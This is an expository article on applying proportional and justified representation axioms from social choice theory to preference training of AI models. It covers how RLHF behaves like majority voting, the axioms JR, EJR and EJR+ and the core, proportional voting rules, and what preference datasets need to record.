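# Proportional and justified representation as guarantees for aligning AI to many people

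## How preference training lets the majority decide

Proportional representation, familiar from parliaments, is the principle that a group of voters who want the same things should get a share of the outcome that matches the group's size. Justified representation is a family of mathematical conditions, which computer scientists have been developing since 2015, that extend this principle to elections without parties. A small body of research now applies both ideas to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Companies train language models on the judgments of many people, and when those people disagree, the usual training methods tend to settle the disagreement in favour of the larger group.

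Annotators, the people whose judgments of a model's responses serve as training data, often disagree. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) quotes figures from a survey of the field for three training projects, where annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Choosing between two responses at random would produce agreement 50% of the time.

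### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training, starts with a language model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response to any prompt. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a step before the reward model is fitted when several annotators judge the same responses. In this step, someone merges the annotators' verdicts, by majority vote or another method. If developers skip it, fitting the reward model still merges the verdicts.

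The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(y) is the score of response y, the formula sets the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ at

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has a score for each response but none for each person, so two annotators who firmly disagree have the same effect on the scores as one annotator who wavers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption behind this, that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth.

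In the last stage, developers treat the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. They look for the policy with the highest expected score, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model.

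### Sixty against forty

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that several annotators rank the responses to a prompt, an explicit voting rule merge their rankings, and the merged ranking train the reward model. Peters criticizes this proposal with an example in which 60% of annotators dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. Because the rule treats each prompt separately, the 60% outvote the 40% every time. Every merged ranking therefore puts the response with emojis below the plain one, and the training data don't reflect the preference of the 40%.

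Ordinary RLHF can produce nearly the same result without merging. The comparisons of the 40% stay in the data, and for two responses that differ only in their emojis, the fitted gap in score is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The effect of that gap depends on β, which controls how far training may move the model and doesn't depend on any group's share of the population. If the starting model uses emojis in half its responses, the trained policy uses them in 40% at β = 1, 12% at β = 5, and under 2% at β = 10. The result at β = 1 matches the group's 40% share only by coincidence. If the starting model had used emojis in 10% of its responses, the same setting would give 7%.

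Without the penalty, a bare majority determines the whole policy. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses, one with support slightly above one half and the other slightly below. RLHF then puts all the probability on the more popular response, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the policy completely. They find the same for Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparison. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent deployments reduce the labels to a majority verdict before fitting a model. In the emoji example, this would remove every comparison in favour of emojis, so no choice of β could recover the 40%.

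Some experimental evidence supports the claim that pooled training behaves like majority voting. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, used answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do in a crash. They trained one preference model per country, had these models vote on new dilemmas, and compared the results with the decisions of a single model trained on all the answers. In the figures Peters presented, inequality in how well the decisions suited each country was almost the same when the most popular action won each vote (a Gini coefficient of 0.34, where 0 is perfect equality) as with the single model (0.35). *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also reports that a single averaged reward serves minority groups worse.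 It used controlled data and groups fixed in advance, so it isolates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in deployed models.

If the 60/40 split fell differently on every prompt, each annotator would win about 60% of the time, and losing any one vote would be a minor grievance. But on emojis each annotator takes the same side every time, so the same 60% always win. Coyne notes that people accept majority rule more easily when they have a chance of being in the majority on later votes about other issues, which a fixed minority does not have.

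The stakes can also be very uneven. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. A comparison shows which response someone prefers, but not how much depends on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

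Whether majority rule is a fault depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, those who supply evidence about a fact, and those who have authority because they represent the wider population. If a response is either true or false, disagreement is mostly error, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove it. If 40% of annotators get the boiling point of water wrong, the model should not get it wrong on 40% of prompts. On questions of taste and value, however, groups can sensibly claim a share of the outcome. Real comparisons mix the two kinds of question, a difficulty that Peters leaves open.

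### The voting rule inside the reward model

With more than two responses, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. For three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, and the options are ranked by total points. In terms of pairwise comparisons, a response's Borda score is equivalently the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

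Siththaranjan and colleagues prove for RLHF that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as Borda scores. Related results appeared in work on ranking tournaments as early as 1929. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score improves the fit, which happens exactly when the response's average chance of winning, as predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula, equals its actual average, the Borda score. The predicted average rises with the fitted score, so the two orders agree. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. Neither assumption holds in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

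The Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two options, but it can pick a different winner when there are three. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer no emojis to a few and a few to many, while the other 40% prefer a few, then many, then none. Per 100 annotators, no emojis gets 120 points, a few emojis 140 and many emojis 40. The compromise of a few emojis wins, even though a majority would choose no emojis over a few in a direct vote. Saying that the majority decides is therefore exact for two options and only roughly right for more. The more serious problem is that preference training combines all the comparisons into a single ranking, hard optimisation concentrates the policy at the top of it, and no part of the outcome is reserved for any group, whatever its size.

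### Axioms, ballots and seats

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers plenty of other rules, which can disagree sharply. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 voters' rankings of three options for which Borda and two other well-known rules each pick a different winner. To choose among rules, theorists rely on axioms, which are properties that a rule must have on every possible set of votes. For example, anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Theorists define the property first and then prove which rules have it, so a rule that passes is guaranteed to have the property even for electorates that nobody has tested.

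Proportionality axioms mostly concern committees. A committee is a set of k options chosen from a larger set, and the options can be people, responses, statements or whole AI systems. Voters typically cast approval ballots, marking each option as acceptable or not without ranking the acceptable ones.

The model for these guarantees is a parliament elected by proportional representation, where a party with 40% of the votes gets about 40 of 100 seats. If the country were instead divided into 100 single-seat districts, and each split 60 to 40 in favor of the same party, that party would win all 100 seats. Preference training resembles the district system, with prompts in place of districts. Proportionality doesn't require parties. Irish voters rank individual candidates under the single transferable vote, and Peters points to two rules for approval ballots, proposed by Edvard Phragmén and Thorvald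 Thiele in the 1890s, that satisfy strong versions of justified representation. The basic version requires that if a large enough group of voters all approve the same option, the chosen committee must include something that at least one of them approves.

### What could count as a seat

A language model has no seats to fill, so anyone who wants to apply these axioms to one must first decide what counts as a seat. The general proposal to use social choice theory in alignment took shape at a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues argued that the theory should inform whom developers ask, in what form, and how they combine the answers. Later that year, Peters made proportionality the aim, objecting that even with a better voting rule for each prompt, the same people can lose on every prompt. Evi Micha took up the theme in a 2025 article in *AI Magazine*, *How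 Proportional Representation Can Shape Artificial Intelligence*.

Peters treats the decision on each successive prompt as a seat to be filled, using a rule that keeps track of who has had their way so far. The emoji lovers should then prevail on about 40% of prompts. Peters warns that proportionality might be lost later, when fitting the reward model or during optimisation, and the arithmetic above shows how it could. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the 40% labelled in favour of emojis from the other 60%, the reward model is fitted to the same mixture as before, the gap is again 0.41, and hard optimisation removes the emojis again. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes procedures that decide each case afresh from procedures that produce one scoring rule and apply it every time. A reward model is such a scoring rule, so Peters's approach is harder to apply to reward models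 than it looks.

Seats can instead be shares of probability under one policy. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a distribution over responses, arguing that any fixed answer to a controversial question omits considerations from one side. Kim and colleagues formalize this idea as an axiom that requires each response's probability to be at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first. If that fraction is 1 and the only choice is emojis or no emojis, the 40% who prefer emojis would get them with probability 0.4 on every prompt. They would not have to wait for a later prompt to be represented, though any one user still sees only one sampled response.

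Other researchers use a set of reward models to represent annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into clusters and fit a reward model to each, and one that directly fits a small set of models whose combined choices match the annotators' split on each pair of responses. If 40% of annotators preferred emojis, two models in a set of five would favour them. There must still be a way to choose which model governs a given conversation, perhaps by letting the user decide or by drawing one at random.

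The seats can also be places on a slate that people see in full. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rule that picks three responses to a prompt and combines them into one reply that lists typical answers. On a larger scale, the slate consists of separate AI systems for different groups, much as a dinner party might split between restaurants when a minority strongly dislikes the majority's choice. They warn that this may divide people needlessly and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

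What a group gains depends on the translation. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish covering the range of views people hold from matching how often they hold them. They illustrate this with a city that splits 50, 30 and 20 percent over car-free streets. A slate of three answers covers every view and can give each the same space, whereas a policy that matched the shares would produce the smallest view one time in five. Basic justified representation requires only coverage, and only for groups above a certain size. Its stronger forms also take the groups' shares into account.

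## Justified representation and its stronger forms

Suppose that 100 annotators each mark which of ten responses they find acceptable, and a developer wants to keep five of the ten. Sixty annotators approve only a1 to a5, and the other forty approve only b1 to b5. Each a has 60 approvals and each b has 40, so if the developer keeps the five responses with the most approvals, the a's take all five places. This is the same situation as the vote on emojis, except that there are now five places to fill.

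The Hare quota is the usual way to work out what the forty can claim. It equals n/k, where n is the number of voters and k is the number of seats. Here it is 100/5 = 20 annotators per seat, so the forty make up two quotas and the sixty make up three. All the axioms in the justified representation family start from this quota. They differ in how much a group must agree on before it has a claim, and in what satisfies that claim.

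### One seat for one quota

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced the basic axiom. A committee W of k options satisfies justified representation (JR) if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve a common option includes at least one voter who approves something in W. A committee of five a's violates JR, because all forty b supporters approve b1 and none of them approves anything in the committee. Replacing one a with a b is enough to satisfy JR, and a committee of one a and four b's also satisfies it.

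Under JR, a group has no complaint once one member approves something in the committee. This may seem weak, but no rule could guarantee that every member approves something in it. *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (Ai and Tao, 2026) gives an example with six voters, two seats and a quota of three. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve one option, voters 3, 4 and 5 another, and voters 5, 6 and 1 a third, so a full quota of voters approves each option. Voters 2, 4 and 6 each approve only one option, all different, so two seats cannot serve all three.

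JR also covers more people than its wording suggests. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) requires that, for every option outside the committee, the people who approve it but approve nothing in the committee make up less than 1/k of the population. With 100 annotators and five seats, at most 19 supporters of any rejected response can lack an approved response in the committee.

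A simple greedy rule always finds a committee that satisfies JR. It picks the option with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats this with the people who remain. If nobody remains and seats are still empty, any options can fill them.

To see why this works, suppose that after k rounds there is a group of at least n/k people who all approve an option c but approve none of the chosen options. They were present in every round, so c always had at least n/k remaining supporters. The rule never picked c, so each option it did pick had at least as many remaining supporters, and each round set aside at least n/k people. After k rounds, all n people have been set aside, so nobody is left to form the group.

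In the running example, the greedy rule picks an a, then a b, and can then fill the remaining three seats with anyone. It can also greatly overrepresent tiny groups. Aziz and colleagues describe an election with 100 voters and three seats, where 98 voters approve both a and b, one approves only c, and one approves only d. The greedy rule picks a or b, then c and d. This outcome satisfies JR, but two voters determine two of the three seats.

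### Several seats for several quotas

Under JR the b supporters can claim one seat whether they number twenty or ninety. Elkind's *Justified Representation in Multiwinner Voting* describes two stronger axioms that guarantee more seats to larger cohesive groups. For any whole number ℓ from 1 to k, a group is ℓ-cohesive if it has at least ℓ·n/k members and they all approve at least ℓ options in common. For every ℓ-cohesive group, proportional justified representation (PJR) requires the committee to contain at least ℓ options that each have a supporter in the group, and extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one member of the group to approve at least ℓ options in the committee.

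With ℓ = 1, both axioms reduce to JR. In the running example, the group of forty is 2-cohesive and the group of sixty is 3-cohesive, so both axioms require exactly three a's and two b's. The committee of four a's and one b satisfies JR but violates both axioms.

EJR implies PJR, since if one member of a group approves ℓ options on the committee, the group as a whole approves at least ℓ. The converse fails when tastes overlap. Aziz and colleagues give an example with eight voters and four seats, so a quota is two voters. Voters 1 to 4 approve only c1, c2, c3 and c4 respectively. Voters 5 to 8 approve the same four options respectively, and each also approves a and b. Voters 5 to 8 therefore make up two quotas with two options in common. If the committee is {c1, c2, c3, c4}, they together approve all four of its members, so PJR holds, but each of them approves only one, so EJR fails.

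EJR is not obviously the better axiom here. Any committee that satisfies it must include a or b, which leaves at least one of voters 1 to 4 with no committee member they approve. Elkind notes that PJR, unlike EJR, is compatible with perfect representation, under which the voters must be divided equally among committee members they approve whenever that is possible. If the seats are answers on a slate and each reader needs only one that suits them, {c1, c2, c3, c4} is hard to improve on. But if each seat is a separate decision, as in the versions of these axioms that Chandak and colleagues use for repeated decisions, voters 5 to 8 have a better complaint, because with two seats of their own they could have had two successes each.

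### Three rules that share out the seats

Thiele's rule is now called proportional approval voting (PAV). Each voter adds 1 to a committee's score for the first option in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. PAV chooses the committee with the highest total. In the running example, three a's and two b's score

60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 40 × (1 + 1/2) = 110 + 60 = 170.

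Four a's and one b score 125 + 40 = 165, two a's and three b's about 163, and five a's 137. PAV therefore picks three a's and two b's.

Aziz and colleagues proved that PAV satisfies EJR in every election. Suppose PAV's winning committee violates EJR, so that everyone in some ℓ-cohesive group approves fewer than ℓ of its members. Then at least one option the group shares, c, is outside the committee. Adding c raises the score by at least 1/ℓ for each of at least ℓ·n/k people, or at least n/k in total. One option must then be removed to restore the committee's size. Removing an option lowers the score by 1/s for each supporter who approves s members of the enlarged committee. Summed over all k + 1 possible removals, these losses are at most 1 per voter, or n in total, so some removal lowers the score by at most n/(k+1), which is less than n/k. Adding c and making that removal therefore raises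 the score, which is impossible because the winning committee already had the highest score.

Aziz and colleagues prove that Thiele's fractions are the only sequence of weights starting with 1 that gives EJR. If some later weight is larger than Thiele's, a big group can take the seat that a group of one quota should get, which violates JR. If it is smaller, some large group can get less than its share.

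Finding the best committee under PAV is computationally hard when there are many options. As a shortcut, Thiele suggested filling the seats one at a time, always with the option that adds most to the score, but this can violate JR when there are six or more seats. A developer can instead start from any committee and keep making swaps that each add at least n/k − n/(k+1) points, until no such swap remains. The final committee satisfies EJR, because the proof shows that any violation leaves a swap of at least that size. With 100 annotators and five seats, each swap adds at least 3.3 points to a score that cannot exceed about 228, so the search ends within 68 swaps.

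The Method of Equal Shares replaces the score with money. The rule dates from 2020, and some cities use it to let residents divide a budget. Each voter gets a budget of 1, and each option costs one quota. An option's supporters split its price equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left. In each round the rule buys the option whose largest individual payment is smallest. In the running example, each of the sixty supporters of an a pays 1/3 for it, and each of the forty supporters of a b pays 1/2. The rule buys three a's, which uses up the sixty supporters' money, and then two b's. In other elections the money can run out before all the seats are filled, and the developer then needs a second rule to fill the rest.

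Equal Shares satisfies EJR too. While every member of an ℓ-cohesive group has at least 1/ℓ left, the group can buy a shared option for at most 1/ℓ each, so the rule charges no one more than that. If the rule stops with one of the group's shared options unbought, some member must have less than 1/ℓ left. The first member to drop below 1/ℓ has spent more than (ℓ − 1)/ℓ in payments of at most 1/ℓ, and so has helped to buy at least ℓ options.

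In Phragmén's rule, each committee member brings one unit of load, which its supporters divide among themselves. The rule picks the committee that minimizes the largest load on any voter. With three a's and two b's, each of the sixty carries 3/60 and each of the forty carries 2/40, so everyone carries 0.05. With four a's, each of the sixty would carry 0.067. Phragmén's rule therefore picks the same committee here as PAV and Equal Shares, and so does his faster version, which adds one option at a time.

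Elkind reports that both versions satisfy PJR and that neither satisfies EJR. The eight-voter example shows why the original rule fails EJR. Choosing c1 to c4 spreads four units of load evenly, half a unit to each voter. Any committee with a or b leaves at least one voter with no load and others with more than half a unit, so Phragmén's rule chooses {c1, c2, c3, c4}. PAV instead chooses a, b and two of the c's, which gives voters 5 to 8 at least two approved options each and leaves two of voters 1 to 4 with none.

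### Just below the quota

If only 19 of the 100 annotators had supported the b's, JR would have allowed five a's, even if those 19 agreed completely. A twentieth supporter would have given the group a claim to representation. Larger groups face similar thresholds. With 39 b supporters and 61 a supporters, EJR guarantees one b and three a's but doesn't determine who gets the fifth seat.

The Droop quota lowers these thresholds. It is the smallest whole number above n/(k+1), which here is 17 annotators instead of 20. A quota of n/(k+1) or less would be too low, because k + 1 separate groups could then each claim a seat when there are only k. With one seat, the axiom applies under the Hare quota only when everyone approves a common option, while under the Droop quota it applies when a bare majority does.

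Rules often give more than the Hare version of an axiom guarantees. With 19 b supporters, PAV scores four a's and one b at 187.75 and five a's at 184.95, so the 19 get a seat. By the same calculation, PAV seats a b for 17 supporters but not for 16, which matches the Droop quota. The greedy rule would seat a b for a single supporter, as long as no other option appealed to the remaining people.

The lower Droop threshold protects smaller groups but is harder to guarantee from a sample. Kehne proves that no number of randomly sampled ballots is enough to secure the Droop version of JR with high probability for every population. Under either quota, a group below the threshold gets no guarantee, and the threshold depends on k, the number of seats. Sixteen annotators out of 100 fall below both quotas for five seats but above both for ten. Whoever chooses the number of responses, statements or reward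 models therefore also determines how small a group can be and still have a claim to representation.

### Groups that almost agree

EJR protects a group only if its members all approve several of the same options, which people seldom do. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, cite experiments in which large cohesive groups were uncommon and even a randomly chosen committee had a fair chance of satisfying EJR. In data like that, a developer's report that a committee satisfies EJR is only weak evidence that the committee represents people proportionally.

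A small change to the running example shows how the protection disappears. Suppose that 25 of the forty approve b1 and b2, while the other 15 approve only b1, and the committee is a1 to a4 and b2. The forty have only one option in common, so EJR doesn't entitle them to two seats. The 15 have no approved option on the committee, but they are too few to make up a quota. The committee therefore satisfies EJR. If the 15 come to approve b2 as well, the committee gains support and loses none. But the forty now share two options, and only one of them is on the committee, so it violates EJR.

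Brill and Peters propose a stronger axiom, EJR+. It requires, for every ℓ from 1 to k and every option c outside the committee, that any group of at least ℓ·n/k supporters of c include someone who approves at least ℓ committee members. The group needs to agree only on c. The committee in the last example violates EJR+ both before and after the 15 change their minds, because b1 is not on the committee and none of its forty supporters approves two committee members. EJR+ implies EJR, because if everyone in an ℓ-cohesive group approves fewer than ℓ committee members, at least one option they all approve must be outside the committee. PAV and Equal Shares both satisfy EJR+, and the EJR proofs above apply unchanged because they use only one shared option outside the committee.

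*An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Dong and Peters, 2026) generalizes the example by calling an axiom monotonic if a proportional committee stays proportional when its members gain approvals. (The Peters of both papers is Jannik Peters, not Dominik Peters, who devised the emoji example.) PJR and EJR are not monotonic, but EJR+ and a matching version of PJR, called PJR+, are. Dong and Peters prove that any monotonic axiom is at least as demanding as PJR+ if it also meets three other mild requirements. It must give a party with 31% of the voters and enough candidates at least three of ten seats. A proportional committee must also stay proportional when losing options are deleted, and when a voter withdraws approval from every option outside the committee. Proving the same for EJR+ requires a further condition about swapping approvals between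 voters, so the case for PJR+ as a minimum is stronger.

EJR+ is also easier to check than the weaker axioms PJR and EJR. To check JR, a program counts, for each option outside the committee, the supporters who approve of no committee member, and compares the count with n/k. For EJR+, it repeats this for each ℓ, counting the supporters who approve of fewer than ℓ committee members and comparing the count with ℓ·n/k. For PJR and EJR, it would have to search for large groups that share many options, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Checking either axiom is coNP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but nobody knows a fast way to rule violations out. An outside auditor with the ballots could therefore check a developer's claim about EJR+ in seconds, but might never finish checking the weaker claim about EJR.

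Even under EJR+, an almost-united group can get fewer seats than its size suggests. Suppose all forty approve b1, but twenty of them also approve b2 and the other twenty approve b3. The committee of a1 to a4 and b1 then satisfies EJR+, because b2 and b3 have only twenty supporters each, and all of those supporters already have b1. PAV also chooses this committee, which scores 165 against 160 for a1 to a3 with b1 and b2. Forty percent of the annotators get one seat in five because a second b would please only half of them.

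### The core

The core, the most demanding idea in this family, drops the condition that a group's members share any option. A committee W is in the core if no group blocks it. A group S blocks W if there is a set T of options such that |S| ≥ |T|·n/k and every member of S approves more options in T than in W. In other words, every member would be better off if the group filled the seats its size entitles it to as it likes and gave up the rest.

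Every committee in the core satisfies EJR, because an ℓ-cohesive group with a complaint could name ℓ of its shared options as T. An example from Aziz and colleagues, with five copies of each voter, shows that the core requires more. There are 100 annotators and ten seats, so a quota is ten. Fifteen annotators approve x1 and y, another fifteen approve x1 and z, and the remaining seventy approve x2 to x10. PAV elects x1 to x10. This satisfies EJR+, because y and z have fifteen supporters each, enough for one seat, and all of those supporters already have x1. But the thirty together are entitled to three seats, and x1, y and z would give each of them two approved options instead of one, so the committee is outside the core. Replacing x9 and x10 with y and z puts the committee in the core.

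However, a committee in the core can still violate EJR+. In the earlier case where all forty approve b1 and then divide over b2 and b3, the committee a1, a2, a3, b2, b3 violates EJR+ because b1 is missing and none of its forty supporters has two approved options. Giving all forty a second option would take b1, b2 and b3, but they can claim only two seats, so no group blocks the committee and it is in the core. It is still a poor choice, since replacing b3 with b1 would help twenty people and harm no one.

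For about ten years, it was an open question whether every election has a committee in the core. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) used computer search to show that one exists when there are at most eight seats or at most fifteen options. PAV always chooses a committee in the core for up to seven seats, which covers the running example. In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots. In September, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that the core is never empty. The result holds for both the Hare and the Droop quota, and a fast algorithm finds such a committee in either case. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the new voting rule and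 the proof in a long interactive session with the three researchers, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof for the Hare quota.

The proof rests on a kind of receipt. Each voter has a budget of 1, pays part of it towards committee members they approve, and keeps the rest as a reserve. The receipt is valid if it meets three conditions:

- No voter pays more for any single option than they keep in reserve.
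- No committee member collects more than one quota.
- For every option outside the committee, its supporters together hold less than one quota in reserve.

A committee with a valid receipt must be in the core. Suppose a group S wants to switch to a set T, and we charge each member for the options they approve in T. They pay their old payment for each option already in the committee and their full reserve for each new one. Each member gains more approved options than they lose, and is charged at least as much for each new option as they paid for any old one, so each pays at least their whole budget of 1 and the group pays at least |S|. But no old option in T collects more than a quota and every new one collects less, so the total is below |T| quotas, and the group is too small to claim |T| seats.

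In the running example, each of the sixty can pay a quarter of their budget to each of the three elected a's and keep a quarter in reserve. Each of the forty can pay a third to each of the two elected b's and keep a third. Every elected a then collects 15 and every elected b about 13.3. The supporters of a rejected a have 15 in reserve and those of a rejected b about 13.3, both below 20. In the example with x1, y and z, PAV's committee has no valid receipt. The thirty hold 30 units in total and x1 may collect at most 10, so at least 20 units stay in reserve. The supporters of either y or z must therefore have a full quota in reserve.

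The new rule chooses the committee and the payments together. Its score equals Thiele's when voters can split their budgets evenly, and is lower when the limit on what an option may collect forces uneven payments. Becker and colleagues then use a swap argument much like the one for PAV. The payments certify a slightly stronger property, core+, which implies both the core and EJR+. Checking whether a committee is in the core is coNP-complete, but checking core+ takes only a linear program, which is a standard, fast calculation. For a slate of twenty or fifty responses, where PAV can miss the core, a developer can now compute a committee and publish the payments as evidence.

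### When annotators rank instead

Preference training mostly records comparisons, which are closer to rankings than to approvals. The oldest axiom for rankings is proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC), which the philosopher Michael Dummett introduced in 1984. A group of voters is a solid coalition for a set of options if every member ranks all of those options, in any order, above everything else. If such a group has at least ℓ·n/k members, PSC requires the committee to contain at least ℓ of the options in the set, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ. If the forty rank the five b's above every a, PSC guarantees them two b's even if they disagree about which b is best.

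The single transferable vote satisfies PSC. It elects any option that a quota of voters rank first, passes on the winner's surplus votes, and eliminates the weakest option when nothing reaches the quota. But solid coalitions are as brittle as cohesive groups. Suppose 24 of the forty put a1 first, ahead of all the b's, while the other 16 put a1 last. The 16 still form a solid coalition for the b's, but they are too few under either quota. The 24 are solid only for a set that includes a1, and electing a1 meets their claim. PSC then allows five a's to be elected, although all forty voters prefer every b to four of those a's. Brill and Peters define a more robust axiom for rankings, rank-PJR+, which the expanding approvals rule satisfies and the single transferable vote does not. The expanding approvals rule treats each voter's top choice as approved, then the top two, then the top three, and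 so on, and elects an option whenever enough voters with remaining voting weight approve it.

PSC depends on which options a group ranks on top, while local stability compares the committee with each option outside it. A committee is locally stable unless a full quota of voters all prefer the same outside option to every committee member. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, motivate this with an example in which 1,000 voters fill ten seats, and 501 of them rank twenty candidates in one order while 499 rank them in reverse. If every elected candidate had to beat every rejected one in a majority vote, the 501 would get all ten seats. With one seat and the Droop quota, a locally stable choice is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote between the two. With more seats, local stability is the counterpart of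 JR for rankings.

Unlike JR, local stability is sometimes impossible to achieve. Aziz and colleagues construct elections that show this, and the smallest can be restated with 100 annotators and five seats. Twenty annotators rank a first and b second, and twenty rank b first and a second. Thirty more care mainly about x, y and z: ten rank them x, y, z, ten rank them y, z, x, and ten rank them z, x, y. The last thirty are split in the same way over three other options. A locally stable committee needs both a and b, since twenty people put each of them first. It also needs two options from each trio. If only x were elected from the first trio, for example, the twenty annotators who rank the trio y, z, x or z, x, y would all prefer z to anything in the committee. A locally stable committee would therefore need six members, which is more than the five seats allow.

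The cause is the cycle within each trio, the same pattern that can leave an ordinary election without a Condorcet winner. *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) shows that a version of the core for strict rankings can be empty for the same reason. It also proves that this core is never empty if the options lie on a line, such as from blunt to gentle, and each voter prefers options nearer to their own ideal point. A developer who collects rankings therefore cannot promise local stability in advance, though how often annotators' rankings contain damaging cycles is an empirical question.

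### Shared values without a shared option

Suppose the forty annotators all want answers that admit uncertainty, but the pool contains ten such answers in different wordings, and four annotators approve each. No wording comes close to twenty supporters, so five a's satisfy JR, PJR, EJR and EJR+. They are also in the core, because the two seats that the forty can claim would please only eight of them. PAV chooses five a's, while the greedy rule picks one a and four of the wordings, which leaves the sixty with one seat in five.

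The forty can object that they share a value, but approval ballots record only which responses each person approves. One remedy is to improve the pool of responses. If it contained a single response that all forty could accept, even JR would require the committee to include something for them. Another remedy is to measure how close people and options are to each other. *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation* (Kalayci and Kempe, 2026) compares several axioms that do this. The counterpart of PJR treats a voter as approving everything within a distance r, and requires PJR to hold for every r. The forty approve nothing in common at a small r, but at a larger r each of them also approves the neighbouring wordings, and if the a's are further away, the group can claim two seats.

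This shifts the difficulty to choosing a distance measure. The forty may still be scattered if a developer measures similarity by wording, but they form a bloc if the measure reflects how openly an answer admits doubt. Someone has to decide which differences between responses matter, and that decision determines which annotators count as alike.

Rankings can partly replace an explicit distance. Kalayci and Kempe show that if voters rank options by some underlying distance, the expanding approvals rule satisfies the distance-based version of PJR up to a constant factor, even if nobody has measured that distance. As the rule moves down the rankings, the forty start to overlap on each other's wordings before they reach the a's. The rule can find this overlap only if the annotators have ranked enough of the options, and someone who has seen only one pair of responses has not.

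## What preference data must record before a group can be seen

Every axiom in the justified representation family assumes complete ballots, meaning that each voter has marked or ranked all the options on a single ballot. Preference datasets rarely contain such ballots. A typical record shows only which of two responses somebody preferred. If developers cannot tell from these records that a group of 40% exists, they cannot give it two of five seats, and nobody can check afterwards whether the group got them.

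### The same forty people or a different forty

Suppose 100 annotators each judge ten prompts with two responses per prompt, and every prompt splits them 60 to 40. In a fixed population, the same forty people are in the minority every time. In a rotating population, the annotators are divided into five teams of twenty, and a different pair of teams is in the minority on each prompt. Five teams make ten pairs, so each pair is in the minority once, and every annotator is in the minority on four of the ten prompts.

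Under majority rule, the same sixty people in the fixed population get all ten decisions they wanted and the other forty get none, while everyone in the rotating population gets six. Following the minority on four of the ten prompts would lower the average from 6 to 5.2 in both populations. In the fixed population, this gives the forty their proportional share of four decisions. In the rotating population, no group was losing every time, so lowering the average achieves nothing. But if the dataset does not record who made each judgment, it is identical for both populations, with sixty votes one way and forty the other on each of the ten prompts.

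Giving each annotator the same identifier on every prompt removes the ambiguity. The identifier can be a random code with no personal details attached. Even two judgments per person help a great deal. In the fixed population, everyone stays in the majority or stays in the minority from one prompt to the next, while in the rotating population people stay on the same side only about 47% of the time. A proportional rule for successive prompts needs such identifiers, and Peters called for datasets that include them.

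Pooling can also mislead someone checking a finished model. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the groups' answers still matches the overall figure of 50%.

### Firm opinions, wavering and indifference

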